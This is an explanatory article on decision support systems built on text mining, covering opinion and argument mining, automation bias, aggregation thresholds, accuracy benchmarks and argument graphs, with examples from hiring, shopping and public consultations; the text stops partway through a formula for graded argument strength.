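# Decision support systems built on text mining: how their recommendations influence human choices and how to measure it

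## What is a decision support system built on text mining?

A decision support system is software that supplies information, a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Many such systems analyse figures, such as sales or stock levels, while those built on text mining analyse written documents. For example, a system might rank 300 applications for one post and summarise each applicant's CV and covering letter in three lines. The recruiter looks closely at the top twenty and invites six people to interview. The recruiter makes every choice but, for most of the applicants, reads only the software's output. Doctors now use similar systems for patient notes, lawyers for case files, and officials for thousands of replies to a public consultation.

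Text mining is the automatic extraction of structured information, such as topics, opinions or arguments, from written text. Budzynska and Villata explain in *Argument Mining* (2016) that automation is needed because a company that takes months to analyse one day's customer reviews gets very little use out of them. Opinion mining is the branch of text mining that identifies what people think of something and how favourably. From "the battery dies by noon" it should extract a negative opinion about one aspect of a tablet, its battery. Opinion mining is also called sentiment analysis, though Budzynska and Villata use that term only for whether the attitude is positive, neutral or negative. Argument mining also extracts people's reasons. It identifies claims, the grounds given for them, and which statements support or attack which. One of Budzynska and Villata's examples is a review that rates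 a hotel at two stars "due to the lack of bar and restaurant facilities". Argument mining extracts both the low rating and the reason for it, whereas opinion mining extracts only the rating.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write language. They can do all the extraction just described and also write the advice.

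### Forms of output, from search results to recommendations

A decision support system built on text mining may give the user a pile of documents or a single instruction. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a way to order such differences by dividing automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. For text, the usual forms of output can be roughly ordered by how much the system has settled before the user starts thinking.

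| Form of output | What the recruiter sees | What the software has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The 90 applications that mention payroll | Which documents count as relevant |
| Highlighted passages | The payroll sentences, marked in each CV | Which parts deserve attention |
| Extracted themes | "Payroll; team lead; relocation" | Which categories describe the applicant |
| Summary | Three lines on each person | What is worth saying, and in what words |
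| Score | "82% match" | How much each quality weighs |
| Ranking | 14th of 300 | How the applicants compare |
| Recommended action | "Invite to interview" | Which option to take |

The order is loose. A page of search results is already a weak ranking, because some results appear above others, and most products combine several forms. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) built a typical dashboard for an experiment on hiring. Its opening screen listed ten applicants, with a few keywords from each CV and an assessment of their suitability. Some participants saw this assessment as one matching percentage, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants could click to see fuller details of education and work history.

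Early mistakes in such a chain also carry through to the end. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works on recruitment AI, that even a perfect ranking cannot recover a qualified candidate whom the initial search missed. For example, a search for "payroll" can miss an applicant who wrote "wages administration".

A summary can steer a choice without recommending anything. This makes a common classification misleading for text, because it calls a system "active" if it offers an explicit suggestion and "passive" if it doesn't. Suppose an applicant has seven years in payroll, once led a team of four, and took two years out to care for a parent. One summary mentions the seven years and the team, while another mentions payroll experience and a two-year gap. Both are accurate and neither gives advice, but a recruiter who sees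 only the summary is more likely to interview the applicant after reading the first one.

Recruiters tend not to count this as influence. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025, and most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said that his organisation does not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring", but he also described how Google's Gemini transcribes his team's conversation with the hiring manager and sorts it into themes. AI then helps to produce the interview questions and the scoring rubric from those themes. Surati and colleagues call AI in this role an "invisible architect". The interviews establish that AI output supplies much of the material for hiring decisions, but people's reports about their own work can't establish how many of those decisions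 would otherwise have gone differently.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Decision support became a distinct research field in the 1970s, and for a long time it mostly meant databases and mathematical models, which were poorly suited to free text. *A Text-based Ontology-driven Decision Support System* (Nguyen Kim, 2018), a master's thesis from Finland, still started from the premise that traditional systems could not make effective use of unstructured data, meaning data without fixed fields.

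Early systems that handled text relied on hand-written rules and on ontologies, which are formal lists of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. An ontology might record that a chartered accountant is a kind of accountant, so that a search for "accountant" also finds chartered accountants. Zhao and Wei describe the same approach in early electronic recruitment, which used exact keyword search, manually maintained fields and taxonomies of skills. Users could inspect the requirements such a system applied, but it could not handle synonyms, skills that a CV implied without naming, or unusual layouts.

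In the 2010s researchers began to combine opinion mining with formal models of choice. *Opinion Mining Meets Decision Making* (Schnattinger and Walterscheid, 2017), for example, proposed the Opinion Mining Architecture. It has two parts, a division taken from SYNDIKATE, a 1997 text-understanding system. One part extracts opinions from texts such as news or public comments. The other ranks them by their usefulness to a particular user, who states priorities as numerical weights. In the worked example, a buyer cares more about a keyboard than about a low price or a premium model, and those weights determine the ranking of two tablets. The trial used a classifier trained on several hundred tweets to track sentiment towards four German banks in early 2017, and found that sentiment fell for two of them around the time they introduced account fees. It tested only the extraction part, and nobody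 used the system to make a decision.

Recruitment platforms took a more statistical approach. According to Zhao and Wei, from about 2018 neural networks learned from past applications which CVs and job descriptions belong together, even when their wording differs. These models inherited the flaws of their training data. For example, the data does not show whether a person who never applied for a job was unsuitable, was uninterested or never saw the advertisement.

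LLMs have been used in these systems since 2023, and they can extract, summarise and advise in one step. One of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description, and regards the answer as "a helpful tip". In the 2017 design, by contrast, the tablet buyer could change the weight on the keyboard and watch the ranking move. A chatbot's percentage comes with no list of extracted facts and no stated weights unless someone asks for them, and even then the model may produce a plausible account of its weighting that had no part in the result. Zhao and Wei want designers to separate the steps, so that the system first gives evidence for each criterion, then judges the criterion supported, contradicted or unknown, and then proposes an action. They note that nobody has yet validated this design as a whole. Older techniques are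 still in use, and a working product may well combine keyword search, hard filters, a neural ranking and an LLM that writes the summaries.

The newest systems can act as well as advise. Zhao and Wei distinguish four levels of permission: to observe, to recommend, to prepare an action for approval, and to execute it. Another of Surati and colleagues' interviewees uses an AI agent that screens applicants on its own and passes about 15% of them, whom she can then "almost blindly" move on to interview. She still feels in control because she is the one responsible. The agent is still nominally decision support, but it is hard to say what she decided about the roughly 85% of applicants who did not pass.

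### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, uses the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error.

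A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. Kupfer and colleagues deliberately included wrong recommendations in their dashboard. For each job, it overrated two of the ten applicants, both of whom lacked an essential requirement. Participants committed this error if they shortlisted either applicant because of the rating, though they could see the evidence against it with one click.

A person makes an omission error when they miss something because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor might prescribe penicillin because an AI summary of the patient's notes left out an allergy recorded four years earlier. Kupfer and colleagues also deliberately included a similar error in their study, an applicant whom the dashboard underrated because it failed to recognise the academic title "Magister". In a ranked list, omission errors overlap with errors of following wrong advice,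 because a low position both advises against an item and makes it easier to miss.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting a system's advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice or, in *VArify* (2026), accepting or acting on incorrect output. For example, a lawyer over-relies on an AI summary of a witness's testimony if they repeat in court a date that the summary got wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An official under-relies if software correctly reports that forty replies to a consultation object to a new road because of flooding, and the official dismisses the report as a glitch.

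Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, but it can also do harm. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions, found that participants made both omission and commission errors when the software was wrong. When its warnings were right, prescribing errors fell dramatically. People who ignored all warnings because some were wrong would lose that benefit.

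Appropriate reliance, then, means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A doctor does this by accepting the medication list in a summary, which matches the notes, and striking out the line about diabetes, which doesn't. A high success rate doesn't prove appropriate reliance. A recruiter who approves every suggestion from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without ever telling good advice from bad. These terms apply only when someone has advice to accept or reject, so they don't cover the doctor who never learned of the allergy.

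### Why a summary is harder to check than a gauge

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation, where a pilot who doubts a reading can often compare it with another instrument in seconds. A user who doubts a text mining system's output has to check it against the original text, which means doing the long reading that the system was meant to spare them.

If an application takes five minutes to read and a summary takes twenty seconds, reading the recruiter's 300 applications takes 25 hours and reading their summaries takes 100 minutes. Checking even one summary in ten against its source adds two and a half hours, which is longer than reading all the summaries. This would give the recruiter a fair idea of how often the summaries are wrong, but 270 would remain unchecked. The same difficulty arises in law, where improving an AI summary of a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony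 before trial) requires exhaustive cross-checking against the transcript, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that people are more prone to automation bias when advice is hard to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found the bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. The prevailing view had tied this bias to multitasking. Few of the studies tested the effect statistically against a control condition, so the pattern is suggestive at best, and the prescribing experiment found no effect of task complexity. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gives a larger and more direct result from a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who were labelling data. Participants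 were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

Readers also can't tell that a sentence is wrong just by looking at it. For an experiment on checking, Irons and colleagues had a language model extract facts from news articles about threatened animals and then write false versions in the same style. One article reported that putting out food for predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. In the false version, the feeding produced "a 35% rise in capercaillie breeding success". Someone who hasn't read the article can't tell which is true.

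Omissions are even harder to detect, because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study from October 2026, cites a clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary for a new patient. It was well written and listed the drugs started in hospital, but it gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and did not mention whether the patient had had a seizure. This is one person's account from an online forum, but it shows that detecting an omission requires knowing what a good summary would have contained. The clinician then had to recover the missing information from the records.

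Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, try to define when a summary leaves out too much. They write the value of a summary of length L as V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L), where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the text is still safe to act on, and C is the attention needed to read it. Shortening a summary lowers C and raises its value, but below some threshold length the text loses the conditions under which its claims hold, and both U and the value collapse. The formula is conceptual and not based on measurements, but it is useful because it makes the threshold depend on the reader's question. Three lines may be enough to rule out an applicant who lacks a required licence, but far too little to choose between two finalists. Linking each claim to the passage behind it lowers the threshold, since the reader can recover what is missing.

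Spitale and Germani therefore worry mainly about summaries that are made to answer one question and later used to answer another. They call this a prediction, and say that nobody has yet traced a machine-made summary from its origin to the document where it ends up. Surati and colleagues describe a first step towards such reuse, in which a recruiter has software summarise each candidate's interview answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is also available, but he says it is "very uncommon" for anyone to read it.

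## How does a system turn opinions in text into a recommendation?

A system that gives advice based on reviews usually follows a fixed sequence of steps. The table shows what each step does for a shopper choosing a tablet.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean | Pages of customer reviews | Separate sentences, ready for analysis |
| Find aspects | "Lovely screen, but it needs charging twice a day" | Screen; battery |
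| Classify sentiment | Each aspect, with its sentence | Screen: positive. Battery: negative |
| Aggregate | Every label for this tablet | Battery: 2 positive mentions out of 18 |
| Weight | Aspect scores and the shopper's priorities | One score for this shopper |
| Rank or summarise | Scores for several tablets, or aspect scores for one | An ordered list, or a short paragraph |

Schnattinger and Walterscheid define an opinion as a record with five fields: the thing judged, the aspect, the sentiment, who holds the opinion and when they expressed it. "The screen of this tablet is good" fills only the first three, so the other two have to come from the username and date on the review. Without the date, the system can't be used to check whether complaints about a battery stopped after the manufacturer fixed it.

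### Collecting texts and finding aspects

The rules for collecting texts determine whose opinions count. Amazon, for example, builds its review summaries only from written reviews of verified purchases, so a two-star rating without text has no effect on the summary.

Older systems then split the text into words, delete those that carry little information, such as "the" and "a", and label the rest as nouns, adjectives and so on. The labels help because nouns often name aspects and adjectives often express opinions. Mistakes here are hard to spot later. For example, if the list of words to delete includes "not", "not good" becomes "good". LLMs skip most of this preparation because they can process the raw text.

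A system can start with a preset list of aspects. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) use five categories for German restaurant reviews in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, which are food, service, ambience, price and a general category for everything else. A short list makes opinions easy to count, but a complaint about wheelchair access would end up under "general" or nowhere. Alternatively, a system can derive the aspects from the texts themselves. Dragoni, Federici and Rexha (2019) do this in *An Unsupervised Aspect Extraction Strategy For Monitoring Real-Time Reviews Stream* with open information extraction, which pulls relations out of sentences without preset categories. They chose it because labelled examples exist for only a few kinds of product, and a live stream of reviews can be about anything.

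Both approaches have trouble with aspects that the text doesn't name. "It tasted really good" is about food, though the word "food" doesn't appear. Albert, Amgoud and colleagues (2011), in *Introducing Argumention in Opinion Analysis*, found harder cases in French reviews. The expression *bon marché* (cheap) conveys both the aspect, price, and the judgement, and a reviewer can praise a hotel's location just by listing nearby sights. LLMs can often infer what such sentences are about, but they also make things up. According to Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Is All You Need*, they frequently return aspects that do not occur in the text, or categories outside the permitted set.

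### Classifying the sentiment

The oldest method looks words up in a sentiment lexicon, a dictionary that gives each word or phrase a value. SenticNet, which Dragoni and colleagues use, covers almost 40,000 concepts on a scale from −1 to 1, and a program can average the values it finds in a sentence. This method needs no training data, and anyone can look up why a sentence got its score. It fails where the meaning depends on context. Albert and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the adjectives in a given domain keep the same polarity whatever they describe, while about 10% change it with the noun, as in "high salary" and "high taxes". Sarcasm is a worse problem, since a sentence like "Brilliant, it died on the second day" contains one strongly positive word and no insult.

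A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled. It can learn that "longer" is good for battery life and bad for start-up time if the training set contains enough examples of both. An LLM needs only a prompt that describes the task and the permitted labels. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot prompting if it contains some.

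One of the main reasons for analysing aspects separately was that a sentence can praise one aspect and criticise another. Dragoni and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review in which the place was awesome and the food quite poor. Their system records both opinions and averages them into a polarity for the whole restaurant, though the reviewer gave no overall verdict and may have cared only about the food. Separating the aspects doesn't help when the same aspect gets both praise and criticism, such as a battery that lasts all day but takes six hours to charge. Donhauser and colleagues' annotation guidelines have a "conflict" label for such cases.

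Liskowski and Jankowski (2026), in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, add two labels to the usual positive, negative and neutral: "mixed", and "unknown" for an aspect that the text doesn't mention. The "unknown" label keeps unmentioned aspects separate from neutral opinions, which human annotators don't always do. Two of the annotators in Donhauser and colleagues' study marked every unmentioned aspect as neutral, so a sentence about food and service also counted as a neutral opinion on price. A system that did this would greatly overstate how many people had commented on each aspect.

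### How accurate are these steps?

Accuracy depends heavily on how much of the task the test covers. In the easiest version, the system receives the aspect and only has to identify the sentiment toward it. On a mixture of 17 public datasets, Liskowski and Jankowski measured 82% accuracy for GPT-4o and 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both general-purpose models from 2024. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned (trained further on this task) reached 93%.

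Such averages hide a weakness with neutral opinions. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT model with a basic prompt labelled 84% of a standard set of reviews correctly. It was right on over 90% of the positive and the negative opinions but only 46% of the neutral ones. A model with this fault labels comments like "the battery is average" as praise or complaints, which makes customers look more divided than they are.

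The harder version gives the model only the sentence. Hellwig and colleagues asked the model for up to four items per opinion: the words that name the aspect, its category, the words that express the opinion, and the polarity. An answer counted as correct only if every item matched the human label exactly. They report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found.

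The method relies on the fact that an LLM's answer can change with the order in which it has to give the items. Four items can be arranged in 24 ways, so the program queries the model 24 times for each sentence. It keeps the 17 answers in which the model was least uncertain, based on the probabilities the model gave to each word, and accepts an opinion if it appears in more than half of them. On one set of restaurant reviews, this scored 41 with no worked examples and 63 with a hundred, compared with 30 and 56 for a single query. On a three-item task, in which the model didn't have to find the opinion words, the score with a hundred examples rose to 75. A version of the same model fine-tuned on the full training set scored 66 on the four-item task and 80 on the three-item task. Scores also depend on the subject of the reviews, and even the fine-tuned model scored only 34 on four items for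 reviews of online courses.

These figures may understate how many opinions the model identified correctly, because exact matching counts "battery" as wrong if the human label says "battery life", a difference that doesn't matter to a shopper. The human labels can also change. When an expert rechecked 1,000 sentences for Donhauser and colleagues under revised guidelines, about 7% of the existing labels needed changing or removing. Hellwig and colleagues also used Gemma 4, an open model that can run on a consumer graphics card, so the largest models may do better. However, they could not rule out that most of the test reviews were in the model's training data, which could have raised its scores.

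For a recommendation, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Random misreadings partly cancel out over hundreds of reviews, but systematic ones, such as missing every complaint that doesn't name the aspect it concerns, remain however many reviews the system reads.

### Aggregation and the effect of a threshold

Albert and colleagues describe the next stage as a table, with a row for each reviewer, a column for each aspect of the product, and a last column for whether the reviewer recommends it. To get a single recommendation from this table, a system can either work out what each reviewer would recommend and combine those verdicts, or combine the reviewers' opinions on each aspect and base a recommendation on the results.

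The recommendation can depend on whether a system first combines each reviewer's opinions into an overall verdict or first combines all reviewers' opinions on each aspect. Suppose a tablet is worth buying only if it is easy to use and has a good battery. Anna thinks it has both qualities, Ben likes only the ease of use, and Carla likes only the battery. Ben and Carla would not recommend the tablet, so a majority vote on overall verdicts goes against it. But two of the three find it easy to use and two like the battery, so a majority vote on each aspect leads to a recommendation. The two methods would agree if the system used averages and everyone rated every aspect with the same weights, but reviewers rarely mention every aspect. Review summaries are generally organized by aspect.

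A simple version of that method needs two formulas. Let N be the number of reviews, n(a) the number that mention aspect a, and p(a) the number of those that are positive. The system keeps the aspect if enough reviews mention it:

n(a) / N ≥ t

where t is the threshold. Each aspect that passes gets a score s(a) = p(a) / n(a), its share of positive mentions. The overall score is the weighted average over the aspects that remain:

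S = Σ w(a) · s(a) / Σ w(a)

where w(a) is the importance of the aspect to the user.

Suppose a tablet has 70 reviews that average 3.0 stars, and the system ignores any aspect mentioned in fewer than 20% of them, or 14 reviews. Ease of use has 20 mentions, 12 of them positive, so it scores 60%. Battery has 18 mentions, 2 of them positive, so it scores 11%. Storage has only 9 mentions, so the system leaves it out, although all 9 are negative and it is the only aspect on which all the reviewers who mention it agree. If the two remaining aspects have equal weight, the tablet scores (60 + 11) / 2, or about 36%.

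The next table shows the overall score for other thresholds and for two shoppers with stronger preferences. The first gives ease of use four times the weight of any other aspect, and the second does the same for storage.

| Threshold | Reviews needed | Aspects kept | Equal weights | Ease of use × 4 | Storage × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | Ease of use, battery, storage | 24% | 42% | 12% |
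| 20% | 14 | Ease of use, battery | 36% | 50% | 36% |
| 26% | 19 | Ease of use | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 21 | None | No score | No score | No score |

The same 70 reviews can therefore produce a score of 12% or 60%. If a rival tablet scores 40% for every shopper, the system would recommend this one to the shopper who values ease of use at any of the first three thresholds, but to the shopper with equal weights only at the 26% threshold. The shopper who needs storage loses most, because at the 20% threshold the system drops storage before it applies the weights, which leaves their score the same as with equal weights.

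A threshold keeps out one customer's odd experience and stray extraction errors, and it keeps the summary short. But it uses frequency as a measure of importance. If two of the 70 reviewers wrote that the tablet overheated and burned them, most shoppers would want to know, yet every threshold in the table would exclude the complaint.

Small changes in the earlier steps can also move an aspect above or below the cutoff. If the software misses five battery complaints because they use phrases like "needs charging twice a day", battery falls to 13 mentions and drops out of the summary too. The same happens if it files 10 of the 18 mentions under "battery life" and 8 under "charging". Readers wouldn't see either change in the finished summary, which would only say that most people find the tablet easy to use.

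The 60% for ease of use is uncertain. At an accuracy of 84%, about three of the 20 labels behind it would be wrong, and if all three were complaints misread as praise, the true share would be 45%. Even with perfect labels, a sample of only 20 mentions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, so the reviews don't establish that most buyers like this aspect.

Finally, the aspect scores leave out many reviews. A single review can mention both ease of use and battery, so the 38 mentions that pass the 20% threshold come from 20 to 38 people. The other 32 to 50 reviewers count only toward the star average.

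### Where the weights come from

In Schnattinger and Walterscheid's tablet example, the buyer gives 60 points for a keyboard, 50 for a price of no more than 700 euros, 40 for a weight of no more than 900 grams and 30 for a premium model. The first tablet is light and premium, so it scores 70. The second is cheap and has a keyboard, and the system's rules class any tablet with a keyboard as premium, so it scores 140 and wins. The first tablet would win only if the buyer gave more than 110 points for lightness. Because the system lists every point, the buyer can see the 30 for "premium" and object to it.

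Adding up points assumes that a strength in one aspect can make up for a weakness in another. A buyer who would never accept a battery that runs out by noon needs a separate rule that excludes such tablets, or a penalty so large that nothing outweighs it. The method also treats aspects as independent, but Albert and colleagues point out that they often aren't. For example, a bright screen matters less if it drains the battery in two hours.

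Weights can also come from the reviews. If a guest calls a hotel good despite heavy aircraft noise because the staff were friendly, Albert and colleagues infer that the guest values friendly staff more than quiet. A system that collects enough of these judgements can estimate what guests in general care about. This saves the user some effort, but a light sleeper who relies on it gets a recommendation based on other people's priorities.

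### How Amazon produces its review summaries

Amazon introduced AI summaries of customer reviews in August 2023. A typical summary has a short paragraph headed "Customers say" above a row of keywords such as "picture quality" or "ease of installation". Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, reconstruct the process from Amazon's public descriptions. First, software extracts the keywords that come up most often across the reviews. Next, a sentiment model takes only the reviews that contain one of those keywords, classifies the tone of each mention, and combines the results into a positive, neutral or negative label for each keyword. Finally, a small language model generates the paragraph from the keywords and their labels.

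Amazon's engineers explain in a 2025 post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*, that they use traditional machine learning for the keywords and sentiment, and a language model only for the writing. They say that such combinations give better control at lower cost than LLMs alone. Cost matters because the system handles over 200 million reviews and ratings a year. It prepares the summaries in advance and updates them as new reviews arrive, without reprocessing old reviews. The post gives no accuracy figures for the summaries.

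Amazon gives an aspect a green tick when most mentions of it are positive. In the 70-review example, ease of use would get a green tick and battery an orange minus sign. An aspect with 12 positive mentions out of 20 gets the same tick as one with 20 out of 20, but shoppers can click on the keyword to see how many mentions are positive and negative, along with extracts from the reviews.

The example's 20% threshold is much stricter than anything visible on Amazon. Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 products in September 2025 and found that the average keyword appeared in about 5% of reviews for products sold by Amazon itself and 6% for other products. Storage, at 13%, could well have been included. But Amazon also limits the number of keywords. No product in the data displayed more than eight, so a ninth theme is left out however many customers mention it.

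Most reviews still have little influence on the result. Zhai and Ching found that mentions of all the displayed keywords added up to 33% of the number of reviews for products sold by Amazon and 45% for other products. The share of reviews that mention any of these keywords must be lower, because a review that mentions three is counted three times. Unlike a star average, which gives every rating the same weight, this method favours reviews that repeat what others say. Zhai and Ching argue that these include fake reviews.

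### What changes when an LLM does everything at once

A shopper could instead paste all 70 reviews into a chatbot and write, "I keep thousands of photos on my tablet. Should I buy this one?" A capable LLM can connect photos with storage and find the nine complaints about storage. This fixes the worst fault in the worked example, because the shopper states the priority before anything is left out. The LLM can also use remarks that don't fit into a table of aspects, such as "fine for reading, hopeless for video", and is more likely to classify "Brilliant, it died on the second day" as a complaint.

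With the chatbot, the shopper loses access to the intermediate results. In the pipeline, anyone with access can look up which reviews counted as battery complaints, correct a wrong label, or lower the threshold from 20% to 10% and see storage return. Nobody can look up how the chatbot read a particular review, how many complaints an aspect needed before the answer mentioned it, or how heavily the photos were weighed against the ease of use. As with the recruiter's percentage match, the model's explanation of its weighting may be wrong. The remaining way to investigate is to change the reviews and ask again, for example by deleting the nine about storage and seeing whether the advice changes. This takes several attempts because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

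Designers can keep much of the LLM's reading ability without giving up the records if they use the model only to extract opinions and leave the counting, thresholds and weights to ordinary code. Liskowski and Jankowski's fine-tuned model, for example, returns a structured list of aspects with a sentiment for each. Hellwig and colleagues also restrict the model's output, so that it can name an aspect only in words that occur in the sentence and must choose the polarity from a fixed list. On the restaurant reviews with no worked examples, this restriction alone raised the four-item score from 33 to 41. The model can still choose the wrong words or the wrong polarity, but a person can now check each opinion against words in the review. Their full method needs more computing, and with a hundred worked examples in the prompt it used about 25 times as much energy per sentence as a single query.

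## How does a system find and weigh the arguments in a text?

A council that asks residents whether to close a street to cars can use opinion mining to count the replies in favour. The count doesn't show why people object, or whether anyone has answered their objections. Argument mining is meant to extract both from the text. It produces an argument graph, a diagram whose nodes are arguments and whose links mark support or attack. A scoring rule can then turn the graph into a recommendation.

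### From replies to a graph

Suppose the council receives three replies. One resident writes, "I've lived here for thirty years. Close the street to cars, because the air will improve." Another writes, "The shops will lose trade." A third writes, "Trade held steady during the trial on the next street."

The system first separates arguments from other text, such as the remark about thirty years. Early tools relied on signal words like "because" and "therefore". *Semi-Automated Argumentative Analysis of Online Product Reviews* (Wyner, Schneider and colleagues) describes a tool that highlighted these words in camera reviews, along with camera terms and words of praise or criticism. A human analyst then worked out the arguments. The tool would catch "because the air will improve", but the other two replies contain no signal words.

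Next, the system labels each piece as a claim (a statement that someone could dispute) or a premise (a reason for or against a claim). For example, "Close the street to cars" is a claim, and "the air will improve" is a premise that supports it. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do both steps at once. The models copy out the text and insert tags where each claim and premise begins and ends.

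The system then takes the statements two at a time and decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tried to improve these decisions by having LLMs debate them. One model estimates how likely each label is. If it isn't confident enough, two others argue for the two most likely labels and a fourth chooses between them. When the models debated only the 332 least certain of 2,407 pairs, they corrected 84 labels but made 48 correct ones wrong. When they debated every pair, they corrected 249 but made 236 wrong, a net gain of only 13, partly because a debater could make a wrong label sound convincing.

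Many residents make the same point in different words, so the system also merges restatements, such as "businesses here will suffer" and "the shops will lose trade". *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before it looks for links between statements. It then builds the graph from the top down. An LLM picks out the main conclusion and lists the statements that directly support or attack it, and the system repeats this step for each of those statements until none are left. Optional steps add premises that the writer left unstated and distinguish two kinds of attack. For example, if someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, a critic can deny that the lawn is wet, or accept that it is but point out that the sprinkler ran overnight.

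For the three replies, the graph is short:

- A: close the street to cars, because the air will improve.
- B: the shops will lose trade. B attacks A.
- C: a nearby trial left trade steady. C attacks B.

### How accurate is each step?

Performance varies widely between steps and between kinds of text. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can tell if a sentence argues for a position, against it or neither. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) included a task on recognising similar arguments, which a system must do before it can merge them. For linking, *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025) reports results for GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on short argumentative texts. Scores are F1 from 0 to 100 unless the table gives a percentage.

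| Step | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find and label claims and premises | Elguendouze and colleagues: student essays | 89 |
| | Election debates | 76 |
| | Informal web texts | 56 |
| Tell "for", "against" and "no argument" apart | Pietroń and colleagues: GPT-5.2, eight controversial topics | 78% correct |
| Link statements that people have already marked | Baba and Chudziak: student essays, no training | Support 63, attack 43 |
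| | Cakar and Kristensson: short texts, fine-tuned model | Support 81, attack 80 |
| Judge how similar two arguments are | Ajjour and colleagues: GPT-4.1, no training | 44 |
| Find links, starting from raw text | Pirozelli and colleagues: abstracts of medical trials | 21 |
| Find links, starting from correct statements | The same abstracts | 52 |

The best models do about as well as people on tidy prose. The score of 89 on student essays roughly equals the agreement between human annotators, though it falls to 85 under a scoring method that better allows for the model's mistakes in copying the text. Consultation replies are usually more like the informal web texts, which scored 56. Training also matters a great deal, since without it Elguendouze and colleagues' models scored at most 23 on any of the texts. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored only 21 when Ajjour and colleagues used it to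 separate arguments from other text in web discussions, though their scoring was stricter and required exact boundaries. Newer LLMs may well do better.

The scores for attack links differ so much partly because of training and partly because attacks were rarer in one of the tests. Only 42 of Baba and Chudziak's 2,407 pairs were attacks, compared with 49 of 434 in Cakar and Kristensson's test. When attacks are that rare, a system that wrongly labels 2% of the other pairs as attacks will produce more false attacks than there are real ones. Real attacks can also be hard to recognise. Pietroń and colleagues found that LLMs have difficulty with implied criticism, such as "Remember what happened to the shops on Station Road".

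Errors also build up from step to step. The link from C to B appears in the graph only if the system finds B, finds C and recognises the attack. Cakar and Kristensson's fine-tuned models found 86% of statements with exactly the right boundaries and 84% of attacks. If those rates held for the street replies and the errors were independent, the link would appear about 62% of the time (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.84). The whole graph, with three statements and two links, would be complete about 45% of the time.

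Pirozelli and colleagues measured this effect directly. Their system scored 52 at finding links in medical abstracts when given the correct statements, but 21 when it had to find them itself. As in the opinion mining tests, exact matching explains part of the drop. On 42 short textbook arguments, where the evaluator ignored small differences in wording, the system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. However, its graphs varied considerably between runs on the same text.

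Consultations also pose a problem of scale that these tests avoid. A thousand statements make 999,000 ordered pairs, so systems often save work by comparing only statements that are close together. Baba and Chudziak compare statements within the same paragraph, and Cakar and Kristensson offer a setting that compares only neighbouring sections. But the objection about trade and the answer to it come from different residents. A system with such a limit might never compare the two replies, so it could miss the link however good it is at recognising attacks.

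### Two ways to reach a verdict

Most methods for getting a verdict from the graph build on a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It ignores what the arguments are about and considers only which ones attack which. One of its rules, grounded semantics, accepts an argument only if other accepted arguments defend it against every attack, or if it has no attackers. The procedure is:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
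2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has only rejected attackers, then go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

In the street example, nothing attacks C, so the procedure accepts it. It then rejects B, which C attacks. B was A's only attacker, so the procedure accepts A. The grounded set is {A, C}, and the system recommends closing the street.

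A graded rule instead gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1:

strength of an argument = 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths)

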